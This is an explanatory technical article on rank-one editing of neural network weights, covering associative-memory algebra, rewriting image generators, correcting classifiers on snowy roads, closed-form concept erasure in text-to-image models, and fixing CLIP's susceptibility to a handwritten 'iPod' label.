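# Rank-one editing of neural network weights, from rewriting image generators to direct low-rank edits of classifiers

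## What a layer's weights store and what it means to edit them

Rank-one editing changes what a trained neural network does by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of a single layer. It is a form of model editing, the practice of correcting one behaviour of a network without retraining all of it.

*Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case, a classifier that identifies vehicles accurately on roadways but noticeably less accurately on snow. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, studied this problem in VGG16, a network that assigns a photograph to one of the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They collected real photographs of fire trucks, school buses, racing cars and four other road-related categories in snow, around 20 for most categories. They changed one rule inside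 the network so that it handles a snowy road as it handles a bare one. A single doctored image was enough to reduce the errors, whereas the usual remedy is to gather many more photographs and train further. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025), which proposes a different editing method, still uses snow as a test and reports improvements of 10 to 20% on snowy scenes.

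### Layers, features and four kinds of network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights W, then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Brown and colleagues write the network as f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1, where layer l computes f_l(x) = σ(W_l x) and σ is the nonlinear function. Real networks have other parts, but an edit changes the weight matrix. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce that error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats.

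Features are the vectors that pass between a network's layers. In an image network, a layer holds one feature vector for each location on a grid over the image. In a language model, it holds one for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The vector that enters a layer at one position is a key, and the vector the layer returns for it is a value. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the sizes for one layer of an image generator. Each key has 512 entries, and each value has 2,304, with 256 for each location in a 3 × 3 patch of the output. The layer's weights therefore form a 2,304 × 512 matrix W that maps a key k to its value, v = Wk.

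Researchers first edited networks this way in 2020, using image generators. A generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, layer by layer. Bau and colleagues worked with StyleGANv2, a generative adversarial network, which is trained against a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. An edit to the model affects every picture it produces afterwards. In one demonstration, the edited model drew trees growing out of church towers where it had previously drawn the tower tops.

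Santurkar and colleagues applied this kind of editing to convolutional classifiers in 2021. A classifier works in the opposite direction from a generator, taking a picture and producing a score for each category. Its convolutional layers apply the same weights at every location in the image, so an edit that changes the response to snow in one corner changes it everywhere.

In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the method to language models, which predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. These models are transformers. Each transformer layer adds two contributions to a running vector for each token, the hidden state: an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them.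 Meng and colleagues edited the second matrix, so their key is the vector that enters it and their value is the vector that comes out. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are unrelated.)

Vision Transformers came last, in 2023, when Brown and colleagues adapted the editing method to one and compared it with VGG16. A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes the patches much as a language model processes tokens, except that each patch can use information from all the others. The terms used to describe these edits have barely changed since. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the standard edit of a language model as a rank-one update to a linear associative memory, with a key for the subject and a value for the target.

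### The linear associative memory

The idea of a matrix as a memory is much older than these networks. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, modelled one group of neurons that projects to another. He assumed that each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. After a pattern f in the first group has occurred together with a pattern g in the second, f alone brings back g, plus an amount of noise that Anderson could calculate. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, formulated the same rule in matrix algebra.

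To store a pair, one adds the outer product of its value and its key to the matrix. An outer product is a column vector times a row vector. For the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the value v₁ = (2, 1) it is

```
v₁k₁ᵀ  =  | 2 | · | 1  0 |  =  | 2  0 |
          | 1 |                | 1  0 |
```

Every column of the result is a multiple of v₁ and every row is a multiple of k₁ᵀ. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows, so an outer product of two nonzero vectors has rank one. We can store a second pair, k₂ = (0, 1) with v₂ = (0, 3), by adding its outer product. The sum W has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), so its rank is two. Multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁ = (2, 1), and multiplying it by k₂ returns exactly v₂ = (0, 3), so one matrix stores both pairs.

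The general case works the same way. If W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, then

Wkⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀkⱼ).

When the keys have length one and are orthogonal (at right angles), every product kᵢᵀkⱼ is zero except kⱼᵀkⱼ, which is one, so Wkⱼ = vⱼ. But a space of n dimensions can hold at most n orthogonal keys, and the features of a real network are far from orthogonal. Suppose k₂ were (0.6, 0.8) instead. Its dot product with k₁ would be 0.6, and the same storage rule would return (2, 2.8) for k₁ rather than (2, 1). The extra 1.8 is 0.6 times the 3 in v₂. Kohonen called this leakage crosstalk.

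Least squares offers a way round the problem. Rather than add up outer products, one looks for the matrix that makes the total error Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² as small as possible. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of a matrix V. At the minimum, W satisfies the normal equation

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

For the two overlapping keys above, the solution has the rows (2, −1.5) and (1, 3), and it returns both values exactly. Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) proved in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* that recall is perfect as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With more than n keys, that condition fails, and the memory returns the best approximation in the least-squares sense.

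Designers of new networks still use both storage rules. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that carries a linear associative memory from layer to layer. It treats the plain sum of outer products as a rough approximation to the least-squares solution, and computes the exact solution instead. Versions with 400 million and 1.5 billion weights predicted text better than three other designs of the same size. The transformer rebuilds this memory each time it runs, whereas rank-one editing applies the algebra to weights that training has already fixed.

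The product KKᵀ in the normal equation is the second-moment matrix, C = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ, the sum of each key times its own transpose. For any direction u of length one, uᵀCu is the sum of the squared overlaps between u and the keys, so C measures how heavily the ordinary inputs use each direction in feature space. In the example with overlapping keys, C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so the keys use the first axis (1.36) about twice as heavily as the second (0.64). C depends only on the keys, so an editor can compute it once from a large sample of ordinary inputs and reuse it for every later edit. Meng and colleagues estimated theirs from Wikipedia text. If the keys average to zero, C is their covariance matrix up to a scale factor; otherwise the two differ.

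The usefulness of C becomes clear from what a rank-one update does to the keys that nobody meant to change. Add Λdᵀ to the weights, where Λ is a column vector and dᵀ a row vector. The layer's output for any key k becomes

(W + Λdᵀ)k = Wk + Λ(dᵀk).

The side effect on k depends only on how much k overlaps with d. In a good edit, d overlaps with the chosen key and hardly at all with other keys. Bau and colleagues used C to find such a d.

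Any weight matrix can be described as an associative memory, even in a network such as VGG16 that wasn't built by storing key-value pairs. If the stored values are defined as whatever the layer already returns for its keys, V = WK, then the normal equation holds automatically and the error is zero. The substantive claim is that a single key stands for something a person would recognise, such as snow or a tower top, and this has to be tested by experiment. Bau and colleagues offer some evidence for it. In their church generator, one key matched similar parts of the scene across many different pictures, and rendering a value alone, with the features everywhere else set to zero, produced a recognisable shape in a small region. This supports the memory interpretation for selected keys in one kind of network, but it doesn't settle whether edits work because of the associative memory or merely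 because a rank-one change is small.

### Three tests of an edit

Researchers judge an edit by three tests. The edit succeeds if the network now gives the desired output for the input used to make the edit, which many papers call reliability or efficacy. It generalizes if the network also does so for related inputs not used in the edit. It has locality, or specificity, if behaviour on unrelated inputs stays the same. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) traces these tests to Eric Mitchell and colleagues, who set them out for language models in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) gives the now-standard definitions, and *HoReN* (2026) still uses them to score its edits.

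For a language model, related inputs are usually rephrasings of the same question, while for a classifier they are other pictures that contain the same thing. A classifier could learn that one snowy picture shows a police van without learning to handle snow in other pictures, so Santurkar and colleagues edited with images from one category and counted errors in the others. Their score, (N_before − N_after) / N_before, is the share of errors that the edit removes. They counted errors only on altered images whose originals the classifier had labeled correctly. The score is negative when an edit causes more errors than it fixes.

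Locality is the hardest of the three to measure well. *HoReN* compares the edited model's output with the original model's, token by token, and so counts a preserved mistake as a success. Other tests measure accuracy against the true answer, as Santurkar and colleagues did on the ordinary test images. The choice of unrelated inputs matters at least as much. Meng and colleagues tried seven editing methods on a benchmark that checks one randomly chosen fact after each edit. They scored between 23.2 and 24.9%, against 24.2% for the untouched model, so the benchmark hardly distinguished them. Damage is more likely to facts closely related to the edited one. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, a better test is to check other Seattle landmarks, and Meng and colleagues built a new test from such related facts.

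A high score on only one of the three tests is weak evidence that an edit worked. An edit that makes a network answer "fire truck" to everything would score perfectly on snowy fire trucks. Papers therefore often combine the three scores in a mean that drops sharply when any one score is low. If success and generalization are 100% and locality is 10%, the ordinary average is 70%, the geometric mean in *HoReN* is about 46%, and the harmonic mean that Meng and colleagues use is 25%.

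### Fine-tuning and feature matching

The main alternative to a rank-one edit is fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on a few new labelled examples. Single-layer fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of one layer and freezes the rest. Later-layer fine-tuning adjusts a chosen layer and every layer after it. Santurkar and colleagues call this global fine-tuning, although it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Even single-layer fine-tuning has far more freedom than a rank-one update. In the generator layer with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, it can adjust 1,179,648 weights independently, whereas a rank-one update is defined by one column vector and one row vector, which hold 2,816 numbers in total.

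Feature matching needs no labels. It starts from an exemplar, a pair of images that the network should classify the same way. The pair consists of an original image x and an altered copy x′, such as a van on a bare road and the same van on snow. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that a chosen layer l gives nearly the same output for both. Brown and colleagues, who call the result output collision, minimise the mean squared difference between the two outputs. If the outputs match exactly, all later layers receive identical input, so the network must make the same prediction for both images. Matching does not correct an error on x, so if the classifier already misclassified the van on the bare road as an ambulance, an exact match will carry that error over to the image with snow.

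## The rank-one rewriting method for image generators (2020)

Fine-tuning can make a generator draw something new. A user alters a few of its pictures by hand, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until the generator reproduces the altered versions while changing its other pictures as little as possible. Bau and colleagues found that this seldom produces a general rule. A StyleGANv2 generator has 30 million weights, enough to fit a few altered pictures without learning to treat similar pictures the same way. In a post announcing their alternative, Bau (2020) wrote that he had been looking since the start of his PhD for a way to reconfigure trained networks without retraining them, and that most ideas do not work.

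The alternative changes the weights of only one layer and measures success by that layer's output features rather than by the finished image. The problem then involves only keys and values, and it has an exact solution if the layer is linear.

### Deriving the update

Let W₀ be the layer's weights before the edit and W₁ the weights after it. As before, the columns of K are the ordinary keys and the columns of V are their stored values. The user supplies one key k* and the value v* that the layer should now return for it. The edit must meet this demand exactly, and otherwise keep the total squared error on the stored pairs as small as possible:

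```
minimise ‖V − WK‖²   subject to   Wk* = v*
```

The method of Lagrange multipliers solves problems of this kind. It assigns one multiplier to each entry of the constraint, and the column vector Λ collects them. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ,

which is the normal equation with one extra term. If the original weights satisfy the normal equation, then VKᵀ = W₀KKᵀ. Substituting this, with KKᵀ = C, gives

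W₁C = W₀C + Λk*ᵀ.

Provided the ordinary keys use every direction at least a little, C has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ on the right, and using the symmetry of C, gives the update:

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The change has rank one because there is a single constraint on a single key, although the problem does not explicitly limit the rank. The row vector dᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k*, depends on the chosen key and on the keys that ordinary inputs produce at the layer. It does not depend on the new value, so an editor can compute d before choosing that value.

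The constraint determines Λ. Multiplying the update by k* gives v* = W₀k* + Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The expression in brackets is a single number, so

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The numerator is the gap between the value the user wants and the value the layer returns now.

### How much damage an edit does

The edit raises the error on the stored pairs, and the size of the increase has a simple formula. Write Δ for W₁ − W₀. Expanding the square gives

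‖V − W₁K‖² = ‖V − W₀K‖² + ‖ΔK‖².

The cross term vanishes because the normal equation makes (V − W₀K)Kᵀ zero. The damage is therefore ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs for ordinary keys. With Δ = Λdᵀ, this equals ‖Λ‖²(dᵀCd), and dᵀCd simplifies to k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Substituting the solution for Λ gives

damage = ‖v* − W₀k*‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Doubling the distance the value moves quadruples the damage. The denominator is large when k* points in directions that ordinary inputs seldom produce, so changing the value for a rare key does less damage than making an equal change for a common one.

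A small example shows the effect of C. Take

```
W₀ = | 1  0 |    C = | 9  0 |    k* = | 1 |    v* = | 1 |
     | 0  1 |        | 0  1 |         | 1 |         | 3 |
```

This C could come from two ordinary keys, (3, 0) and (0, 1), both of which W₀ returns unchanged. The layer currently returns (1, 1) for k*, so the gap is (0, 2). The direction C⁻¹k* is (1/9, 1), the denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 10/9, and Λ is (0, 1.8). The update is

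```
Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = | 0    0   |
            | 0.2  1.8 |
```

The edited matrix returns (1, 3) for k*, as required. It now returns (3, 0.6) for the first ordinary key and (0, 2.8) for the second. The squared errors are 0.36 and 3.24, which sum to 3.6, matching the formula.

Now ignore C and look for the smallest change to the weights that meets the same demand. That update points along k* itself:

```
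(v* − W₀k*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*) = | 0  0 |
                           | 1  1 |
```

It also returns (1, 3) for k*, but the ordinary keys give (3, 3) and (0, 2), so the damage is 9 + 1 = 10. The sum of its squared entries is smaller than the other update's (2 against 3.28), but it does almost three times the damage because it changes the response to the first axis, which ordinary inputs use heavily.

Gradient descent on the loss ‖v* − Wk*‖² produces this plain update. The gradient is −2(v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ, so each step adds a column vector times k*ᵀ, and the sum of all the steps still has rank one. Fine-tuning a linear layer on a single pair is therefore already a rank-one edit, and C changes the direction of that edit. An experiment in which a rank-one edit beats ordinary fine-tuning is not enough to show that C caused the improvement.

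### How an edit spreads to other keys

The same algebra gives the edited layer's output for any other key k. Define its share of the edit as

s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Then W₁k = W₀(k − sk*) + sv*. Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023) derived this form in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, when they adapted the method to text-to-image generators. The edit removes the part of k that resembles k*, with resemblance measured using C⁻¹. The old weights process the rest, and the layer adds the same share, s, of the new value v*. In the example, s is 0.3 for (3, 0) and 0.9 for (0, 1).

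Generalization and locality both depend on s. If the edit puts a hat on one horse, the heads of other horses should have shares near one, and trees and fences should have shares near zero. The minimization penalizes damage to ordinary keys but has no term that rewards generalization. Only experiments can establish whether the keys of other horses' heads resemble the chosen key, because that depends on the trained generator.

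### From a matrix to a real layer

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, 256 × 512 × 3 × 3 in the generator layer described earlier. Usually, each output location is described as gathering features from a 3 × 3 patch of the input. Bau and colleagues describe the same computation from the input side, with the key at one input location contributing features to each of nine output locations. Flattening the 256 output channels and nine locations into one dimension gives the 2,304 × 512 matrix.

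Because neighbouring patches overlap, each output feature is a sum of contributions from up to nine keys. The memory description fits best when a patch keeps its meaning without its neighbours. To check this, the researchers rendered patches in isolation and compared them with same-sized patches cropped from complete pictures, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how much two collections of images differ. By this test, the most suitable layers for editing were 6 to 11 in StyleGANv2, and 4 and above in Progressive GAN, an older generator.

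Real layers are also nonlinear. After the matrix multiplication come a bias, the nonlinear function, a normalisation step and style modulation, which adjusts the features differently for each picture. The formula for Λ no longer applies. The researchers kept the direction d = C⁻¹k* and searched for Λ by gradient descent:

Λ₁ = argmin ‖v* − f(k*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖,

where f is the whole layer, nonlinear steps included. Their reasoning is that d describes the input side of the matrix, while the nonlinear steps act on its output. This is a plausible argument for keeping d, but it does not prove that d is still the best direction.

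"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" tests two ways of running the search. The first optimises Λ directly. The second, projected gradient descent, updates all the layer's weights and, every ten steps, removes any part of the change that does not lie along d. The main results use projected gradient descent, with 2,001 steps per edit.

A pasted object usually covers many locations, each with its own key. For S keys, the method uses S directions, dᵢ = C⁻¹k*ᵢ, as the columns of a matrix D, and the update becomes ΛDᵀ, with rank at most S. In the linear case, Λ also has an exact solution, Λ = (V* − W₀K*)(DᵀK*)⁻¹, if the chosen keys are linearly independent. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, used this solution to merge separately trained additions to a text-to-image model, such as one user's dog and a circular garden gate. They estimated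 C from about 1,000 captions, and a merge took about two seconds.

### Copy, paste and context

Using a direction for every location under a pasted object would tie the edit closely to one picture. Bau and colleagues therefore built an interface in which the user specifies separately what the generator should draw and where. In their example, the user copies a rider's helmet from one generated picture and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The copied features become the target value V*, and the features under the pasted region become the keys K*. The user then marks the heads of several other horses as context, and these regions determine the direction of the update.

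The context can contain far more keys than the rank of the edit allows, so the program has to summarise them. It first multiplies each context key by C^(−1/2), the matrix that gives C⁻¹ when applied twice. After this step, called whitening, ordinary keys are, on average, equally strong in every direction. The program then finds the S directions in which the whitened context keys are strongest and multiplies those directions by C^(−1/2) again. With one context key and S = 1, the result is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, as in the derivation. With several keys, the procedure favours directions that are stronger in the marked regions than in ordinary ones. A feature that is strong everywhere in the generator's pictures therefore has little influence on the result, even if every marked head has it.

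Applying one edit takes about eight seconds on a single GPU. After the helmet edit, the generator drew hats on horses of different types and poses, although its training photographs contained no horses with hats. Other edits lengthened horses' tails and removed earrings from faces. Removing glasses required a rank-three update, which left the side pieces on some faces. The galleries in the paper probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, since they show the twelve pictures out of 1,000 that best match the context direction.

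### Adding and replacing objects

The main experiment tested three edits on 10,000 generated pictures each. One made faces smile with an open mouth, one replaced church domes with pointed spires, and one replaced domes with trees. The researchers used a recognition network to count the smiling faces and another to count the dome pixels that had changed to the intended category. They measured unwanted change with LPIPS, a distance between two pictures based on the internal features of an image network, where zero means no difference. They applied it only outside the region that was supposed to change.

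"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" compares its rewriting method with fine-tuning a single layer, fine-tuning all the weights, and a program that finds matching points in two images and copies the edited pixels from one to the other.

| Method | Smiling faces | Unwanted change | Dome to spire | Unwanted change | Dome to tree | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, projected gradient descent | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
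| Rewriting, Λ optimised directly | 87.4% | 0.14 | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| Rewriting, direction from one image | 82.1% | 0.05 | 90.1% | 0.04 | 39.7% | 0.03 |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |
| Copying pixels | 94.8% | 0.32 | 70.0% | 0.08 | 46.4% | 0.09 |

Single-layer fine-tuning did 7 to 15 times as much damage as rewriting the same layer. Rewriting also changed more of the domes in both dome edits. In 1,000 paired comparisons of smiling faces from the two methods, viewers judged the picture from single-layer fine-tuning more realistic only 6.8% of the time.

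Rewriting raised the share of smiling faces by only six percentage points, from 78.4% in the unedited generator, and most of the faces that had not smiled before still did not. Copying pixels and single-layer fine-tuning both produced more smiles but caused much larger changes elsewhere. The test pictures were generated with a setting that reduces variety to improve quality, so the figures may not hold for unusual pictures.

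Using context regions from several pictures improved all three edits. The gain was largest when turning domes into trees, where the share of dome pixels that changed rose from 39.7% to 48.7%. This fits the account of how edits spread, since a direction computed from several domes should resemble the keys of more domes.

The experiment does not establish the role of C. Rewriting differs from single-layer fine-tuning in both its low rank and its choice of direction. The researchers did not test an update of the same rank along the keys themselves, which would have separated their effects. The tree edit had rank one, but the spire edit had rank ten.

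### Removing watermarks

The church generator sometimes drew text that resembled the watermarks on stock photographs, across the middle or along the bottom of the picture. The existing remedy, GAN Dissection, finds the units (single feature channels) most closely associated with an object and sets them to zero. The researchers marked the text in ten generated pictures and identified 60 such units.

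The rewriting edit used the ten marked pictures as context, which set a single direction. Its target was one picture from which zeroing 30 units had removed the watermark. The researchers counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures. The unedited generator produced 64 in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing 30 units removed all the watermarks in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left 4 at the bottom and began to distort the buildings. The rank-one update left none in either place.

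The researchers expected the rank-one edit to only loosely approximate the 30-unit change it imitated, but it worked better than that change. This suggests that the context direction captured something common to both kinds of watermark. However, the comparison is narrow. It has no fine-tuning baseline, and the claim that the rest of each picture barely changed is based on inspection rather than measurement.

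### Reversing a rule about light

The most ambitious edit targeted a relationship between distant parts of an image. A Progressive GAN trained on kitchens had learned to pair bright windows with reflections on shiny tables. When the researchers activated the units associated with windows, the model added both windows and reflections on the tables.

The researchers generated 15 scenes in two versions, one with windows and one without, and a user marked the areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed. They then used gradient descent to change one layer so that these areas came out dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. They repeated this for each layer and kept the edit to layer 6, which had the lowest error. In the edited generator, adding windows reduced the reflections. The paper shows pictures of the result but reports no success rate.

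For this edit, the program applied a singular value decomposition to the accumulated change every ten steps. This splits a matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size, and the program kept only the largest. The edit's direction therefore came from the training error, not from C. The experiment is good evidence that a rank-one change can reverse a fairly abstract rule, but it doesn't support choosing C⁻¹k* as the direction.

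### Edits that change shapes

Rewriting worked best when the generator could already draw the new content somewhere. Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, tested it on a different kind of edit, such as warping a cat's ears into curls. They measured the LPIPS distance between each edited picture and the intended result, within the region that should change. On cats, rewriting scored 0.53 at both rank one and rank 50, while their method scored 0.30. The results for horses and houses followed the same pattern. Their method learns both factors of a rank-50 update from ten warped examples and takes 20 to 40 minutes to train.

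Raising the rank from 1 to 50 hardly helped the rewriting method, so low rank cannot explain its failure. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's training objective, which suits copying and pasting. Wang and colleagues' own method compares whole images instead of the features of one layer, and it also varies the colours and textures of the examples during training. Because the two methods differ in several ways, the result does not show that the direction from C caused the failure.

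### Where the theory is approximate

The derivation assumes that the layer is a least-squares store, but training gives no reason to expect this. Gradient descent adjusts all the layers together to produce realistic pictures, and it never minimises ‖V − WK‖² for some list of values in one layer. The algebra still holds if V is defined, as before, as the layer's existing outputs. The damage formula then gives the total squared change in those outputs, and the update is still the one that minimises it. But this is guaranteed only for the linear part of one layer. Later layers can amplify some changes and suppress others, and squared distance treats all output features as equally important.

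Because of the nonlinear steps, the method used to find Λ matters in practice. In the main experiment, optimising Λ directly caused between three and a half and five times as much unwanted change as projected gradient descent, although both methods allowed the same directions of change. Under the linear theory, the two methods should give the same result, because the best Λ for one key is unique. Some of the locality in the published results therefore comes from the optimisation procedure, which the theory does not describe.

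Editors also have to estimate C from a sample of keys. The data are thinnest in the directions that inputs seldom use, which C⁻¹ weights most heavily. If the sample in the worked example gave 0.5 instead of 1 for the second entry of C, the formula would predict a damage of 1.9, while the true damage would be 3.7. The best possible edit does 3.6, so the error distorts the prediction much more than it worsens the edit. A real layer has hundreds of directions, and with too few samples the estimate of C may have no inverse.

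An update can also do little total damage but seriously harm a rare pattern. The update that used C did less total damage than the plain update, 3.6 against 10, because it changed the output for the common key less. But it changed the output for the rarer key (0, 1) more, from (0, 1) to (0, 2.8), while the plain update changed it to (0, 2). In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a related least-squares edit: the more a concept the editor wants to preserve overlaps with the edited concept, the more the edit disturbs it.

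### Closed-form edits of text-to-image models

Wang and colleagues gave up the closed-form solution, but many methods for editing text-to-image diffusion models have kept it. These models start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt. In models such as Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters through purely linear matrices in the cross-attention layers, so the algebra applies to those matrices exactly. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replaced C with a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives a softened version of the plain update. An edit took about 0.4 seconds and carried over to 69% of pictures for related prompts, but correct results for unrelated prompts fell from 90% to 68%. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, instead built C from a list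 of concepts to protect. They could erase 100 artists' styles with little loss of quality, but at 500 the pictures deteriorated badly. Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, kept the original formula, estimated C from Wikipedia text, and edited the network that reads the prompt. Their method did better than that of Orgad and colleagues on both related and unrelated prompts, though editing a different network may explain this as well as the choice of C does. Zhang and colleagues used null-space projection, which confines the update to directions that the protected concepts do not use. When they erased one of ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of the other nine fell by 2.4 percentage points on average, against 6.7 for the method of Gandikota and colleagues. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, found that closed-form erasure weakens on the larger Stable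 Diffusion XL, where the cross-attention matrices hold 340 million weights instead of 19 million. They improved it by forcing most of those weights to zero. The newer generator FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, according to *EraseAnything++* (2026). Zhang and colleagues edited its embedding layers instead, and a classifier then recognised the erased object in 1% of pictures, down from 91%.

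## Rewriting image classifiers from a single example pair (2021)

People edit a generator to change what it draws, but they usually edit a classifier to keep its prediction the same when some detail of the picture changes. Santurkar and colleagues were concerned with rules that classifiers learn by accident, such as recognising cows partly by the grass they tend to stand on. Further training on cows in other places might help, but it is hard to predict how far the improvement will carry over. A network trained on cars with wooden wheels may still fail on a scooter with wooden wheels. The researchers wanted to change how the network processes the wheel, so that one correction would cover every vehicle.

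### From a pair of images to keys and values

Wooden wheels are their running example. The user takes a photograph x of a car, marks the wheels with a mask (a map of the pixels that belong to them), and makes a copy x′ in which the marked pixels show wooden wheels. The two images form the exemplar. The edit then takes four steps:

1. Run x′ through the network up to the chosen layer, and record the features that enter the layer at the wheels. These are the keys.
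2. Run x through the network, and record the features that leave the same layer at the same locations. These are the values.
3. Compute one direction for the update from the keys and the second-moment matrix C.
4. Use gradient descent to find the column vector Λ that brings the edited layer's outputs for the keys as close as possible to the values.

After the edit, the layer maps the features of a wooden wheel to something close to the features of an ordinary wheel, so the later layers can work as before. The calculation doesn't use a class label, such as "car" for the car in the photograph, so the edit might also help with trucks and scooters.

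The two images line up pixel for pixel, so each key has a matching value at the same location. The user doesn't have to find the new value in another picture and paste it in, as they did with the generator. The layer's grid is much coarser than the image, so the program shrinks the mask to fit. In the last convolutional layers of VGG16, a picture 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 14 locations wide, so each location corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

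A wheel covers several of these locations, each with its own key, but a rank-one update has only one direction. The method therefore summarises the keys by their top eigenvector, the vector u of length one for which the sum of squared overlaps Σ(uᵀk)² is largest. Suppose that two locations on the wheel have the keys (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1). The sum of their outer products is

```
| 32  4  4 |
|  4  1  0 |
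|  4  0  1 |
```

Multiplying this matrix by (8, 1, 1) gives 33 times the same vector, and 33 is the largest eigenvalue, so u points along (8, 1, 1). It consists mostly of the first feature, which both keys share, with little of the features that appear at only one location. The row vector of the update is (C⁻¹u)ᵀ, with u in place of the single key k*.

The update as written in the paper computes the eigenvector first and then applies C⁻¹, whereas Bau and colleagues whitened the keys before looking for the strongest direction. The two orders give the same direction for a single key but can give different directions for several.

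If S is the set of marked locations, the search for Λ minimises

Σ ‖v*ᵢⱼ − f(k*ᵢⱼ; W + Λ(C⁻¹u)ᵀ)‖,

where the sum runs over every location (i, j) in S, and f is the whole layer, as before. A user with several exemplars adds the marked locations of each one to S.

ResNet classifiers needed an extra adjustment. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its input to its output through a skip connection, which can dilute or even cancel an edit made inside the block. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last convolution in a block and treated the sum as that layer's output. An edit took a little more than a minute on a consumer graphics card. Their published code reuses parts of the program that Bau and colleagues wrote for generators.

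### Vehicles on snow

For the snow test, the exemplar was an ImageNet photograph of a police van. The researchers marked the road by hand and replaced it with a snow texture taken from a photograph on Flickr. They then edited the last convolutional layer of VGG16 so that the keys of the snowy road produced the values of the bare one. Police vans were not among the seven test categories, so any improvement had to carry over to other categories, and it also had to carry over from an artificial snowy road to real ones.

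Before the edit, the classifier labelled a racing car in snow as an amphibious vehicle, a motor scooter as a snowmobile, and pictures of a car wheel and a traffic light as snowploughs. The edited classifier labelled all four correctly. Accuracy rose in several of the categories, whereas neither single-layer nor later-layer fine-tuning on the same exemplar improved it.

Santurkar and colleagues show the accuracies before and after the edit only in a bar chart, and the samples are small. A single photograph changes accuracy by about five percentage points in a category with about 20 photographs, and by about eleven points for traffic lights, which have nine. The test is therefore better evidence that the edit helps than of how much it helps.

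An edit that makes a classifier treat snow as road could reduce accuracy on images where snow is a useful clue, such as pictures of skis. To check this, the researchers used a segmentation program, which assigns each pixel to a kind of object or surface, to find the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy on these images fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images. This is reassuring, but the sample is again small, and a classifier can often recognise a picture containing snow from other things in it. The researchers warn that the edit would be a poor choice if some categories depended on snow.

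### A written label that misleads CLIP

The other practical test concerned CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP compares each picture with the names of categories, so it can sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained on. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found that CLIP often classifies a household object as an iPod if someone sticks a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it.

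Santurkar and colleagues reproduced this typographic attack on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They photographed a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle against a plain background. CLIP classified all six objects as iPods when they had a handwritten "iPod" label attached, but classified them correctly when the attached paper was blank, so the writing caused the errors.

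The edit was meant to make the word produce the same features as a blank area. The researchers tried two exemplars, the photograph of the labelled teapot and an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word typed onto it. For each, they made the matching clean image by covering the word with a white patch. Rewriting with either exemplar corrected all the errors.

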